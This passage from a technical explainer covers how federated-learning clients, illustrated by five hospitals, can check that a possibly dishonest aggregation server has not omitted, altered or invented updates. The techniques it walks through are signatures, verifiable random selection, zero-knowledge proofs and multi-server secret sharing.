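A contributor list can also name a client that doesn't exist. Suppose the server invents a sixth hospital, F, with an update of 11. Anyone can compute the hash of 11, which is 28 (the remainder when 2<sup>11</sup> is divided by 101), so the server can add it to the list. The product of the five real hashes leaves a remainder of 10, so the product of all six leaves the same remainder as 10 × 28 = 280, which is 78. The server reports a total of 36, and the hospitals accept it because 2<sup>36</sup> also leaves 78.

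The arithmetic is correct for the six names, so to catch F, the hospitals need to control who can add a hash to the list.

### Registered keys and signed hashes

The signatures that protect the hashes from tampering can also keep F out if the hospitals accept only signatures that match a key in a public-key infrastructure. *AHSecAgg and TSKG* (2023) describes a typical one, a bulletin board where each party can post only its own keys.

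F has no registered key, so the hospitals reject its hash. If they also refuse to count any key twice in a round, the server can't add B's 6 a second time.

Protocols that hide updates by other means need signatures too. *TAPAS* (2026), which splits the aggregation between two servers, assumes that clients sign their messages because a malicious server could otherwise submit inputs in their names. *OPA* (2024), in which each client communicates only once per round, has a similar weakness without signatures, even if every client is honest. Adding privacy noise would limit what leaks but wouldn't stop the server from forging messages. To reduce traffic, clients can use aggregate signatures, which combine many signatures into one short value.

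All clients also need to see the same list of names. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) has every client sign the list it received, much as the repaired VeriFL does. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), clients receive lists from several intermediate servers and treat any difference between the lists as a sign of an attack.

This is nearly enough for five hospitals that have exchanged keys in person, since each would notice a sixth name at once. But nobody can recognise the names in a federation of 100,000 phones.

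### A draw that the server can't steer

In phone federations, the server can also fill a round with dishonest clients, because only a few hundred clients take part in each round and the server normally chooses them. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 100,000 clients, 99% of them honest. The other 1,000 are enough to fill a whole round, and their signatures all pass because they have valid keys.

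The remedy is to let chance choose, in a way that everyone can check. A *verifiable random function* (VRF) produces a number that looks random to everyone except the holder of a secret key, who can prove that it is the right number. It works in three steps:

1. A client has a secret key and a matching public key, and the public key is in the register.
2. In each round, the client applies the function to its secret key and a public input, such as the round number. It gets a number and a short proof.
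3. Anyone can check the number, using the public key, the public input and the proof.

Only one number passes the check for each key and input, so a client can't draw again if it dislikes the result. Nobody can predict the number without the secret key, so the server can't look for rounds in which the clients it favours will be selected.

Suppose each client draws a number from 0 to 99 and takes part if the number is less than 40. If A draws 12, B 85, C 47, D 26 and E 61, then A and D take part. The server can't replace D with E, because E can't produce a valid proof for any number except 61.

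In the version of zkFL that runs with a blockchain, Wang and colleagues use verifiable random functions to select some of the registered clients in each round. The network then broadcasts the selected clients' public keys to the miners (the computers that maintain the blockchain), which check the keys. The selected clients train, then sign commitments to their updates, and the server's proof that it added the updates correctly has to cover those signatures. To insert a fake update, the server would therefore need a client that is already registered and was selected for that round.

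A VRF can also sort clients into groups. *ClusterGuard* (Zhao, Wan and Guan) runs secure aggregation separately in each group, so each client shares keys with fewer others. If the server can influence the grouping, it can place one honest client among colluders, leaving that client with no privacy. To prevent this, each client applies its VRF to the round number and sends the result and proof to the others through the server. The clients verify all the proofs in one batch and stop if the check fails. They then combine the results bit by bit into one shared random value. An ordinary hash of the client's own number, the shared value and the round number determines its group, so every client can work out the others' groups.

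This draw decides which group a client joins, but ClusterGuard relies on a public-key infrastructure to decide whether the client may join the federation. Its threat model partly assumes an honest-but-curious server, and its proofs concern privacy, so the scheme doesn't give the hospitals proof that a total is correct.

### Lotto

Jiang and colleagues designed Lotto for a malicious server that colludes with some of the clients. Clients communicate with the register directly, because the server could tamper with anything it passed on. A round goes like this:

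1. The server announces the round number, the number of participants it wants (*s*) and the size of the population (*n*).
2. Each client applies its VRF to the round number. It volunteers if its number falls in the lowest 1.3 × *s*/*n* of the range.
3. The server picks *s* of the volunteers at random and sends them the list, with everyone's numbers and proofs.
4. Each participant looks up the listed keys in the register and checks that every client on the list won its draw. It also checks that the list has exactly *s* entries and includes itself.
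5. The participants sign the list, and the server passes on the signatures. A participant stops if any signature is invalid or covers a different list.

The factor of 1.3 is included because a draw with an expected *s* winners would often produce too few. It also gives the server some room to cheat in step 3. If 260 clients volunteer for 200 places, a dishonest server can discard 60 honest ones and keep every colluder. On average, this raises the colluders' share by a factor of at most about 1.3.

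The server could also understate the population in step 1, which would widen the winning range and let in more colluders. Clients therefore refuse to take part if *n* is below a minimum fixed in advance. They also refuse a round number that the server has used before, since it would give the same draw again.

For example, a population of 200,000 clients might include 1,000 colluders, with 200 participants in each round. If each client volunteers with a probability of 0.13%, an average of 1.3 colluders volunteer per round. At least 11 would have to volunteer for colluders to make up more than 5% of the participants. Jiang and colleagues calculate the chance of this as about 1.3 in ten million, whereas a server that picks the participants itself can exceed 5% every time. If the secure-aggregation threshold is above 53% of the participants, the chance that the server can read an individual update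 falls from certainty to less than one in 100,000.

In tests with up to 700 clients, Lotto lengthened rounds by at most 10% and increased traffic by less than 1%. Participants' own work took up to 40% longer, but they work in parallel, so this barely delayed the round.

In a simpler version, the server makes the draw by applying a public function to the clients' public keys. This is slightly faster, and clients can still check the draw. But the server can work out in advance which rounds each client will be in, so Jiang and colleagues prefer the version with secret keys.

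Many servers prefer clients with fast connections or useful data over a random sample, but clients can't check the measurements behind that choice. Lotto lets the server exclude the worst clients by its own criteria, then draws at random from the rest. A dishonest server could exclude only honest clients, so the protocol limits how many it may exclude. If 5% of clients collude and the server may exclude up to 75%, colluders could make up at most 20% of the remaining pool. In the experiments, excluding 20% of clients was enough to train about as fast as a leading method that picks the best clients directly.

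All this protects a checked total only if clients accept signed hashes from listed participants and nobody else. Lotto doesn't ensure that later stages use the same list, but with secure aggregation the server has little reason to switch lists, because clients share mask secrets only with participants on the list they checked.

### A register that the server controls

Lotto keeps the colluders' share of a round close to their share of the register. It can't help if the server has filled the register with its own devices, because each of them has a valid key, a valid signature and a fair chance of being selected.

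Protocol designers often rely on other systems to keep out fake clients. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) assumes that the server doesn't simulate clients and leaves prevention to a public-key infrastructure. *STAR* (2021), a protocol for collecting reports from many users, treats clients injected by a malicious server as unavoidable. It limits how long they can do harm and refers to identity-based certification for further protection.

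These arrangements assume that registered clients are real users. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, point out that nothing in federated learning enforces this. They argue that even a public-key infrastructure needs the server to behave properly while it collects the keys, and that a malicious server could register its own devices before training starts. They consider this practical because Google researchers once added 189 devices of their own to the training of the company's phone keyboard for a research project.

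Jiang and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that registering millions of identities is expensive because a register usually asks for a unique, verifiable identifier, and they cite a Hong Kong certificate that requires a personal identity document. The disagreement is mostly about numbers. In the population of 200,000 above, one of 189 extra devices would volunteer only about once in four rounds under Lotto, whereas a server free to choose the participants could put all 189 in one round of 200. But even one invented client can badly skew a plain average.

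The obvious fix is to have someone other than the server run the register. This suits hospitals because public authorities already license them. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026), a licensing board, health ministry or consortium body issues each hospital a signed credential, which can expire or be revoked. A program on a blockchain then accepts commitments to updates only from hospitals with valid credentials.

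The team tested this on 546,028 hospital admissions, divided among ten simulated hospitals that trained a model to predict deaths. Up to 15 fake hospitals joined from the tenth round. The register accepted none of their 15,785 commitments, and the model scored almost the same as without an attack (0.873 against 0.874, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Without the register, when fake hospitals made up half the participants and all sent the same random update, taking the median of the updates produced a model no better than guessing.

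Registering commitments added about 1% to training time on a local test network. A round with ten hospitals would have cost about $28 in fees on the main Ethereum blockchain and about $0.14 on a network built on top of it. Five hospitals with a shared list of keys could avoid the blockchain.

Tertulino and colleagues assume that the issuer is honest and keeps its signing key safe, the cryptography holds, the blockchain preserves its records, and the aggregator combines exactly the admitted updates. Because of the last assumption, the scheme only keeps outsiders away from an honest server. Its commitments are ordinary hashes, which the hospitals can't combine to check a total, so a consortium that distrusts its server would have to add a check that can verify the total. Credentials also don't stop a licensed hospital from sending false updates, as the team confirmed by experiment.

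*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a trusted third party would have to verify that the server doesn't control the clients. A ministry acting as registrar can do that for hospitals by checking their licences. It is much harder for phones, because an identity document shows that a person exists but not whether someone paid them to enrol.

*Device attestation* checks the equipment instead of the owner. A protected part of the processor measures the running software and signs a report with a key that the device's user can't extract. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a system built for small devices. Its report records the steps of the training program and how the program used important values such as the model's weights. The report also includes a fresh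 number from the server, so a client can't reuse an old report.

Sentinel protects the server from its clients, and it assumes that the party checking the reports is trustworthy and the hardware is tamper-resistant. Clients would have to check each other's reports to protect themselves from the server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) raises this possibility for devices with suitable hardware. Even then, a report shows what a device is running but not who owns it, so the server's operator could buy genuine phones that would pass the check.

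A third approach tolerates a limited number of fake or colluding clients. *AHSecAgg and TSKG* assumes that at most a third of users are malicious, a common limit in secure aggregation. This assumption can fail if the client register admits too many fake users.

### Missing privacy noise

Fake and missing clients also weaken *differential privacy*, which limits what anyone can learn about one client from the result. The clients add random noise so that including or removing one client's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the *distributed* version, each client adds a share of the noise, and secure aggregation hides the updates until the shares have added up.

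Suppose the five hospitals want the noise on their total to have a standard deviation of 5, which is a variance of 25. The variances of independent noise add up, so each hospital adds noise with a variance of 5. If the server omits D, it also removes D's noise, and the standard deviation falls to about 4.5. Each hospital can allow for this by adding a little more noise.

Invented clients are worse. If the server claims that ten clients are taking part and five of them are fake, each real hospital adds noise with a variance of only 2.5, and their combined noise has a standard deviation of 3.5. Noise from the fake clients doesn't help, because the server knows it and can subtract it. For the same reason, Boenisch and colleagues conclude that proofs of correct noise from every client wouldn't solve the problem.

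Jiang and colleagues measured the effect in a federation of 700 clients, with 70 participants per round, training on handwritten character recognition. They planned for an ε of 6 over 50 rounds, but the actual ε was 11.8 when 40% of participants added no noise. This raised the guaranteed limit on the change in probability from a factor of about 400 to more than 130,000. In their larger example with 1,000 colluders, a server that picked the participants could push ε to 265, which gives no meaningful protection, while Lotto kept it at 1.8.

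Boenisch and colleagues say that users who don't trust the server can either stay out or each add enough noise to protect themselves without anyone else's help. If the five hospitals chose the second option, each would add noise with a variance of 25. The noise in the total would then have a standard deviation of 11.2, more than twice the planned amount, and the model would be less accurate. A protocol in which the clients jointly generate the full noise would avoid the extra noise, but in 2023 the team knew of none and expected one to be too resource-intensive for large models. Attestation might help, because the server can't subtract the noise of its own devices if trusted hardware generates each client's noise and hides it even from the device's owner.

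## Proving the whole aggregation without revealing the updates

A federation can also require the server to prove that it followed the agreed rule. The usual tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Hospital D, for example, could prove that the number in its commitment is less than 10 without revealing that it is 7.

The prover has a public *statement* and a *witness*, the secret values that make the statement true. It writes the rule as a *circuit*, a fixed list of additions and multiplications, and proves that it knows a witness that satisfies the circuit. In a *zk-SNARK*, the type that zkFL uses, the proof is a single short message, so anyone can check it later without contacting the prover.

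### One round of zkFL

Wang and colleagues designed zkFL against a server that omits, replaces or invents updates. At the start, the server and every client generate their keys, and a public-key infrastructure tells each client the others' public keys. A round then goes like this:

1. Each selected client *i* trains on its own data and gets an update, *w<sub>i</sub>*.
2. The client picks a random number, *s<sub>i</sub>*, and computes *g*<sup>w<sub>i</sub></sup> · *h*<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup>, where *g* and *h* are public elements of a large group. This is a *Pedersen commitment*, the kind that e-SeaFL builds on.
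3. The client signs the commitment and sends the server the update, the random number, the commitment and the signature.
4. The server adds up the updates, multiplies the commitments to get a commitment to the total, and generates the proof.
5. The server sends every client the total, the commitment to it and the proof. The clients continue training only if the proof is valid.

For the five hospitals, let *g* be 2 and *h* be 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101.

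| Hospital | Update | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 48 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 67 |
| D | 7 | 2 | 41 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| Combined | 25 | 15 | 87 |

The public statement consists of the five commitments, the five signatures and the combined commitment, 87. The witness consists of the five updates, the five random numbers and the total, 25. The circuit accepts them only if three conditions hold:

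1. Every commitment matches the update and random number in the witness. For D, 2<sup>7</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> must leave 41.
2. The total equals the sum of the updates.
3. Each signature comes from the client whose commitment it covers.

### Why a false total fails

Wang and colleagues argue that a server can't produce a valid proof for a manipulated total. Suppose it omits D's 7 and reports 18. The statement still contains D's commitment, so the witness must include the 7 that matches it. The updates in the witness add up to 25, so a total of 18 violates the second condition.

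Replacing D's 7 with a 1 fails for a different reason. If the server keeps D's commitment, 41, it needs a random number that gives the same commitment for 1. In this tiny group 76 works, but in a real group, finding such a number requires solving a discrete logarithm problem. If the server makes a new commitment to 1 instead, it can't sign the new commitment as D, so the third condition fails.

An invented update of 11 isn't part of the sum over A to E, so a total of 36 breaks the second condition. The server could add the invented hospital F to the statement, but then it would need a signature that matches a registered key.

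All of this depends on the statement naming every client selected for the round, and the protocol as described doesn't handle dropouts. If D's connection fails, an honest server has no commitment or signature from D, so it can't complete a proof about all five hospitals. If the hospitals accept a proof that names only four, they can't tell whether D dropped out or the server omitted it. zkFL therefore suits a consortium that will repeat a round when a member is missing.

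The proof hides the updates from the other clients but not from the server. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* that a correct proof of aggregation doesn't stop the server from extracting information from the clients' models.

For a plain sum, hospitals that are allowed to see the total don't need the proof. The server can announce the total, 25, and the sum of the random numbers, 15. Each hospital then computes 2<sup>25</sup> × 3<sup>15</sup>, gets 87, and compares it with the product of the five signed commitments. A zero-knowledge proof is more useful when the checkers mustn't see the total, or when the aggregation rule is more complicated than a sum.

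### What the proof costs

Wang and colleagues tested zkFL on image and language models using the Halo2 proof system. For ResNet50, an image model with 23.5 million parameters, the server needed 54.72 minutes to generate one proof, and checking it took about half as long. Over 100 rounds, the server would spend almost four days generating proofs, and each client would spend almost two days checking them.

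The clients also have to compute a commitment for every parameter. This took 10 to 20 minutes for ResNet18, which is about half the size of ResNet50, and 25 to 45 minutes for the larger ResNet34.

Wang and colleagues consider the ratio of proving time to checking time favourable, because the server usually has far more computing power than the clients. But people normally choose zk-SNARKs because they are very fast to check, and here the checking time grows with the size of the public statement, which holds a commitment for every parameter of every client. A hospital could set aside a machine for the check, but a phone couldn't do it.

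Traffic is a smaller problem. The commitments take up twice as much space as the update, so a ResNet50 client handles about 1.5 gigabytes per round instead of about 0.5. The proof adds only 628 kilobytes. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes about 12 seconds. The protocol doesn't change the training calculation, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Letting a blockchain check the proof

In the blockchain version of zkFL, miners check the proof on the clients' behalf. The server sends the miners the proof and the commitments, which reveal neither the updates nor the total. If the proof is valid, the miners add a hash of the combined commitment to the blockchain. The next round's clients, picked with verifiable random functions, train from the model only if they find this hash.

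The clients have to wait until nobody can reverse the entry. Wang and colleagues put this at about an hour on Bitcoin (six blocks) and 15 minutes on Ethereum. Fifty rounds would therefore mean waiting about 50 hours on Bitcoin or 12.5 on Ethereum, on top of the time the server and miners need for the proofs. The models reached the same accuracy as without a blockchain but took longer.

Storing a hash on Ethereum costs 20,000 gas, the unit used to calculate fees, while storing a one-megabyte model costs at least 625 million. The miners still have to receive all the commitments, which the team suggests keeping in decentralised storage instead of broadcasting repeatedly.

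### Faster proofs

Newer systems have much shorter reported times, but their proofs cover different things. In *zkFL-Health*, Sharma, Petrovic and Kaushik (2025) simulated a consortium of five hospitals that train on chest X-rays and intensive-care records. Their server runs on a data-centre graphics processor and uses *folding*, which merges the repeated steps of a calculation before proving them. The ResNet-50 proof took 112.5 seconds on this server and about 25 minutes on ordinary processors.

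Part of the speed comes from proving only the accumulation steps. A *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of the processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read, has to guarantee the rest. Unlike zkFL, it hides the updates from the operator, but the hospitals have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might still extract data from such hardware through side channels, such as tiny differences in timing.

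*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) proves the complete weighted average, but for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each client's whole message took up 105 kilobytes, compared with about 500 megabytes for a ResNet50 update. The proof also covers the weights, because each client proves how many records are in the dataset it has committed to and the server has to use that number. In this version the updates are public and only the datasets stay hidden, so a hospital could also check the average by recomputing it.

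| System | Model | What the server proves | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet50, 23.5 million parameters | The sum, the commitments and the signatures | 54.72 minutes | About 27 minutes |
| Sharma and colleagues | ResNet-50, 23 million parameters | The accumulation steps | 112.5 seconds | Under 10 milliseconds |
| George and colleagues | Small digit network, five clients | The weighted average of the recorded updates | 121 seconds | 1.36 seconds |

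*Secure UAV-assisted Federated Learning* (2025), which covers federations supported by drones, reports a far lower proof generation time of 1.46 milliseconds for a model with about 230,000 parameters. At zkFL's rate per parameter, the same model would take about 32 seconds, more than 20,000 times as long. That difference is hard to explain by better software alone, so anyone considering such a system should first find out exactly what its proof covers.

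### When the server is supposed to leave clients out

To resist poisoning, some federations use *robust aggregation*, in which the server rejects or gives less weight to updates that look unlike the rest. A dishonest server can then omit D's update and plausibly claim that it was an outlier. George and colleagues point out that such filters leave no evidence for others to check. An honest children's hospital may also look like an outlier because its patients differ from everyone else's.

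*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes CustodianFL, an early attempt to make exclusion checkable. The server first compares each client's model with the last global model and with that client's model from the previous round. If they are all similar enough, it excludes nobody. Otherwise it measures each model's distance from the last global model and removes any model whose distance is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the average. The server attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it ran this procedure correctly.

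With a limit of λ standard deviations, the chance of wrongly removing an honest client is at most e<sup>−λ²/2</sup>/(λ√(2π)), or about 0.15% when λ is 3. The bound assumes that the distances follow a normal distribution, so a hospital whose patients are always unusual can't rely on it.

### Proving who was an outlier

Lesaignoux and colleagues (2026) let clients check both the exclusion and the sum over the updates that remain. Many robust rules are too expensive to prove. Taking a median requires sorting, for example, and Krum compares the distances between all pairs of updates. The team therefore chose a rule that needs little more than additions, multiplications and comparisons:

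1. Each client scales its update to a length of 1. It publishes a commitment to every entry and to the original length, and sends the values themselves to the server.
2. The server adds up the scaled updates to get a reference.
3. For each client, the server calculates the *cosine similarity* between the scaled update and the reference. This measures how closely the two point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.
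4. The server keeps the updates whose similarity reaches a public threshold, restores their original lengths and averages them.

In the two-parameter example from the section on tags, the hospitals' updates were (4, 1), (6, 0), (5, 2), (7, 3) and (3, 4). The threshold here is 0.903, the value the team used in its timing tests.

| Hospital | Update | Similarity to the reference | Kept (1) or rejected (0) |
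|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 0.990 | 1 |
| B | (6, 0) | 0.926 | 1 |
| C | (5, 2) | 1.000 | 1 |
| D | (7, 3) | 1.000 | 1 |
| E | (3, 4) | 0.858 | 0 |

The server rejects E, and the average becomes (5.5, 1.5) instead of (5, 2).

The first of the proof's three parts shows that the server calculated the similarities correctly from the published commitments. The circuit works with squares to avoid division and square roots, which are awkward to prove. For E, the square of its product with the reference is 16.8, below the 18.6 needed to reach the threshold.

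The second part deals with the ones and zeros in the last column. The server commits to each value and proves that it equals 1 exactly when the client reached the threshold, without revealing to anyone else which clients got a 0.

In the third part, the server proves that it multiplied each update by its 1 or 0, added up the results, and divided by the number of updates it kept. That number stays hidden. Anyone can combine the commitments to the ones and zeros into a commitment to their sum, 4, and the server proves that it divided by the committed value.

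The hospitals therefore learn that (5.5, 1.5) is the correct result of the rule, but not that the server rejected anyone. Lesaignoux and colleagues hide the rejections so that attackers can't use them to adjust their updates until the updates just pass. But this also prevents E from learning that it was rejected. If E is the children's hospital, its updates could fail in every round, and all the proofs would still be valid. Publishing the list of rejected clients would make the proofs simpler, and a consortium whose members trust each other's data might prefer that.

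If the server used the average similarity as the threshold instead of a fixed number, it would exclude B too, because the average in this example is 0.955. The team warns that automatic thresholds can exclude up to half of the honest clients when nobody is attacking. Its fix is an extra test, also provable, that first checks whether the similarities fall into two groups.

### How well the rule works and what it costs

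Lesaignoux and colleagues tested their rule on handwritten characters, tweets and artificial data, with six kinds of poisoning attack and 10% to 40% of clients malicious. On average, accuracy was 2.67 percentage points lower than with plain averaging and no attack. The drop was 2.82 points for the median, 4.14 for Krum, and between 10 and 22 for three methods that try to identify malicious clients. The team's earlier method, which is too complicated to prove efficiently, had a drop of 1.82 points.

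The provable rule did about as well as the median, which is quite robust. On the handwriting dataset, the server classified every client correctly under five of the six attacks, but only about 81% of them when 40% of clients used the sixth. The experiments used the fixed threshold and assumed that no client dropped out.

The table gives the team's estimates of the proof times, which it calculated by counting cryptographic operations.

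| Parameters | Clients | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 seconds | 842 seconds |

At the scales the team tested, its prototype took minutes to run and the proofs were hundreds of megabytes in size. Lesaignoux and colleagues consider this acceptable for organisations that train on medical scans, since collecting and preparing the scans takes far longer than one round of aggregation.

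### What the hospitals still have to trust

The protocol handles omission better than zkFL because the server doesn't write the statement it has to prove. Clients post their signed commitments on a bulletin board where nobody can change or delete entries. The set of inputs closes at a deadline, and whoever checks the proof builds the statement from every validly signed commitment on the board. If the server leaves out D's commitment, its proof is for the wrong statement and the check fails.

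A client that loses its connection before posting its commitment isn't part of the round. But if D's commitment reaches the board and its update doesn't reach the server, the hospitals again can't tell who is at fault.

The hospitals must therefore trust the board and its deadline. They also need signatures that cover the round number and allow each member one submission per round. The outlier test stops being reliable if more than half of the clients are malicious.

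In the basic version, the server checks that clients have scaled their updates correctly, so a server colluding with a client could accept an update of the wrong length. Clients can prevent this by proving that their updates have the correct length. For a million parameters, each client would need about 156 seconds to produce this proof, and checking the proofs of 100 clients would take another 168 seconds.

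Lesaignoux and colleagues don't hide the updates from the server, because they thought that hiding updates, filtering them and proving the result together was too much for one paper. Kasyap and colleagues do all three by splitting the work between two servers.

### Clients that prove their own updates

PoCoFL, by George and colleagues, gives the server much less room for judgement. Each client proves that its own update meets a condition that the federation agreed on in advance, and anyone can check the proof. In the simplest version, the client commits to its dataset and proves that the updated model's error on that data is below a fixed limit. The server then proves that it counted every recorded update exactly once. A hospital with unusual patients can meet this condition more easily, because its update has to work on its own data and doesn't have to resemble anyone else's.

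In a simulation with 100 clients, 20% turned malicious in two rounds and sent a model that always answered "0". After 100 rounds, accuracy was 49.4% when the server rejected updates that broke the rule and 33.1% when it accepted everything. The simulation did not generate any proofs, which were timed separately. A client needed about 80 seconds to generate a proof whose error calculation covered only four small images. Proving the same thing for a hospital's full dataset would take far longer.

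The client's proof doesn't show that its data is genuine. George and colleagues suggest that clients register a commitment to their dataset when they join, so they can't swap it later. The paper's security analysis assumes that the server and the clients don't collude.

The server's proof covers only the updates it has recorded. George and colleagues explicitly exclude the case in which the server drops an update before recording it, and they suggest using a public append-only log to address this.

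## Dividing the aggregation among several servers

Most of the checks so far test a calculation that one server did alone. A federation can instead divide the calculation among several servers, each of which holds only a piece of every update. If one server tampers with its pieces, they may no longer be consistent with the other servers' pieces. Every server works on every client's update, unlike in the design of Del Pozzo and colleagues, which moves clients between aggregators at random.

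### One update in two shares

Hospital D's update is 7, and all arithmetic is again modulo 100. D draws a random number, 62, and sends it to one server. It sends 45 to a second server, because 62 + 45 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. These two numbers are called *additive shares* of the update. Each looks random on its own, so neither server learns anything about the update unless the two cooperate.

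| Hospital | Update | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 81 | 23 |
| B | 6 | 35 | 71 |
| C | 5 | 58 | 47 |
| D | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| E | 3 | 14 | 89 |
| Sum | 25 | 250, that is 50 | 275, that is 75 |

Each server adds up its own column. The two sums, 50 and 75, add up to 125, which is 25 modulo 100. The hospitals don't need a mask for each pair, and if D loses its connection before it sends anything, the servers add up the values from the other four.

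Splitting the updates into two shares hides them but doesn't protect the total. If server 2 announces 69 instead of 75, the hospitals get 19, and server 2 can do this without knowing anything about the updates. Omitting an update is harder for one server alone. If server 2 skips D's 45 while server 1 keeps D's 62, the result is 80 instead of 18, the total without D. With a realistic modulus, the result would be a huge random number that is clearly not a model update.

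### Three servers with overlapping shares

Overlapping shares can expose a false sum. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) describes Clover, a three-server system that uses *replicated secret sharing*. Each client splits every value into three shares and gives each server two of them, so two servers hold every share.

Suppose the three shares of the total are 40, 61 and 24, which add up to 125. To compute the total, each server gets its missing share from one of the other servers.

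| Server | Shares it holds | Share it receives | Total if all are honest | Total if server 1 cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 and 61 | 24, from server 2 | 25 | 19 |
| 2 | 61 and 24 | 40, from server 3 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 24 and 40 | 61, from server 1 | 25 | 19 |

In the last column, server 1 has lowered its copy of the second share from 61 to 55. It sends the 55 to server 3, so servers 1 and 3 both get 19. But server 2 has its own copy of the 61 and receives the 40 from server 3, so it still gets 25.

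Each server then hashes the new global model and sends the hash to the other two. An ordinary hash is enough, since it only has to show whether the copies are identical. With the small hash from the earlier examples, servers 1 and 3 would send 98 and server 2 would send 10. If any two hashes differ, the servers abort the round. They can't just accept the majority's model, because in this example the majority has the false total.

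Clover also needs checks for two earlier steps. To save traffic, its clients send only the largest entries of their updates (0.1% to 5% of all entries in the tests), and the servers put them back in their original positions without learning those positions. A dishonest server could corrupt an update at this stage, so each client attaches a linear tag and splits both the tag and its key into shares. The servers recompute the tags from the rearranged data and abort if they don't match.

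The other step is adding random noise for differential privacy. Each server contributes some, and a dishonest one could ruin the model by adding far too much. To check server 1's noise, server 2 adds some of its own, and server 3 tests whether the sum has the right statistical distribution. A slight bias could still pass the test, but Xu and colleagues consider its possible effect insignificant.

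The checks protect the result only if at most one of the three servers is dishonest. In the tests, ten clients took part in each round and the connections ran at a simulated 100 megabits per second. The checks increased the servers' time per round from about 8 seconds to 28 for a model with 431,080 parameters, and from about 3 minutes to 11 for one with 11.2 million. For the larger model, each server exchanged 5.2 gigabytes with the others, up from just under 2. At the simulated speed, this transfer takes about seven of the 11 minutes, so servers in well-connected data centres should be faster. The clients' traffic hardly changed, but each client's computing time for the larger model rose from 14 to 31 seconds.

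### How many servers have to be honest

Zhou's two-server scheme, which uses the tags from the hospitals' two-parameter example, assumes that the servers don't collude with each other or with the clients, though either server may be dishonest on its own. The clients download the total from one server and the combined tag from the other, so neither server can change both to match. If the tag doesn't match the total, the clients abort. Each server also supplies only half of the key that generates the secret numbers behind the tags. With the modulus used in the tests, a server's chance of forging a result is less than one in a billion billion.

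The scheme also protects the initial model, which many other schemes trust without checking. Zhou points out that a backdoor in the initial model can survive until the end of training. If the federation starts from random parameters, each client generates them from two seeds, one from each server, so neither server can choose the starting point.

Zhou lists threats that include servers skipping part of the computation, planting backdoors or returning crafted results, which amount to omission and substitution. The tags catch a server that skips an update after both servers have agreed to count it. To reach that agreement, the servers exchange lists of the clients they have heard from and count only those on both lists. As in other designs that tolerate dropouts, a server can leave a client off its list and blame a lost connection. The guarantee does not cover invented clients, because a client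 that a server invents is in effect colluding with it.

In a test with 1,000 clients, 20,000 parameters and 5% dropout, one server needed 270 milliseconds of computing per round and the other needed 384. Each client uploaded 156 kilobytes, about the same as for an unprotected update, and its tag took up 8 bytes.

In SealAgg, Gao and colleagues give the three servers different roles. Each client adds to its update two secret weighted sums of the update's entries, much like linear tags. It also adds a "heartbeat" value that ties the update to its context, which should make it harder for a server to reuse the update elsewhere. The servers add up this checking material together with the updates and do all the checking themselves.

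This suits phones, but the clients must then trust the servers to report the result of the check truthfully. Gao and colleagues say their method detects a malicious server that tampers with the total (substitution). A consortium would want to know whether it still does so if two of the three servers collude, and whether honest servers can finish a round after detecting a false total. The paper's summary describes the checks as a small part of the overall overhead.

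PRoVeFL needs the fewest honest servers, only one out of two or more. Its clients encrypt their updates so that the servers can calculate with them but can decrypt them only together. Kasyap and colleagues wanted to support rules against poisoning, such as Krum and the trimmed mean, but these rules compare and sort values, which is very slow on encrypted data. PRoVeFL therefore multiplies the values by a jointly generated secret number before decrypting them. This hides the values but keeps their order, so the servers can quickly sort the decrypted numbers.

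According to Kasyap and colleagues, clients can then verify both the total and that the server used the rule. Their threat description covers all three manipulations (injected updates, omitted contributions and an altered result). Of the 16 earlier frameworks they compare, nine are meant to withstand malicious servers, but only four of those nine also let anyone verify the aggregation.

In Clover and in Zhou's scheme, a dishonest server can't pass off a false total, but it can ruin every round by causing an abort. Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu, in *Mario*, describe a protocol that still produces the correct result if fewer than half of the servers are malicious. With five servers, two may be dishonest. A round works like this:

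1. The servers jointly create an encryption key. They split the matching decryption key so that any three of them can decrypt together but two can't.
2. Each client encrypts its update and sends it to one of the servers, the leader, with a proof that its entries lie within the allowed range.
3. The leader adds up the encrypted updates without decrypting them.
4. The other servers check that the result really is the sum of the clients' messages. Otherwise, the leader could hand them D's encrypted update and have them decrypt that instead.
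5. Three or more servers decrypt the sum, and the clients accept the result on which the majority of servers agree.

Going with the majority is safe here because most of the servers are honest and each of them has checked the sum before decrypting it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no protocol can guarantee a correct result if more than half of the servers are malicious, because they could override the rest. With one honest server out of three, PRoVeFL can therefore guarantee at most that the clients will notice a false total, not that they will get the correct one.

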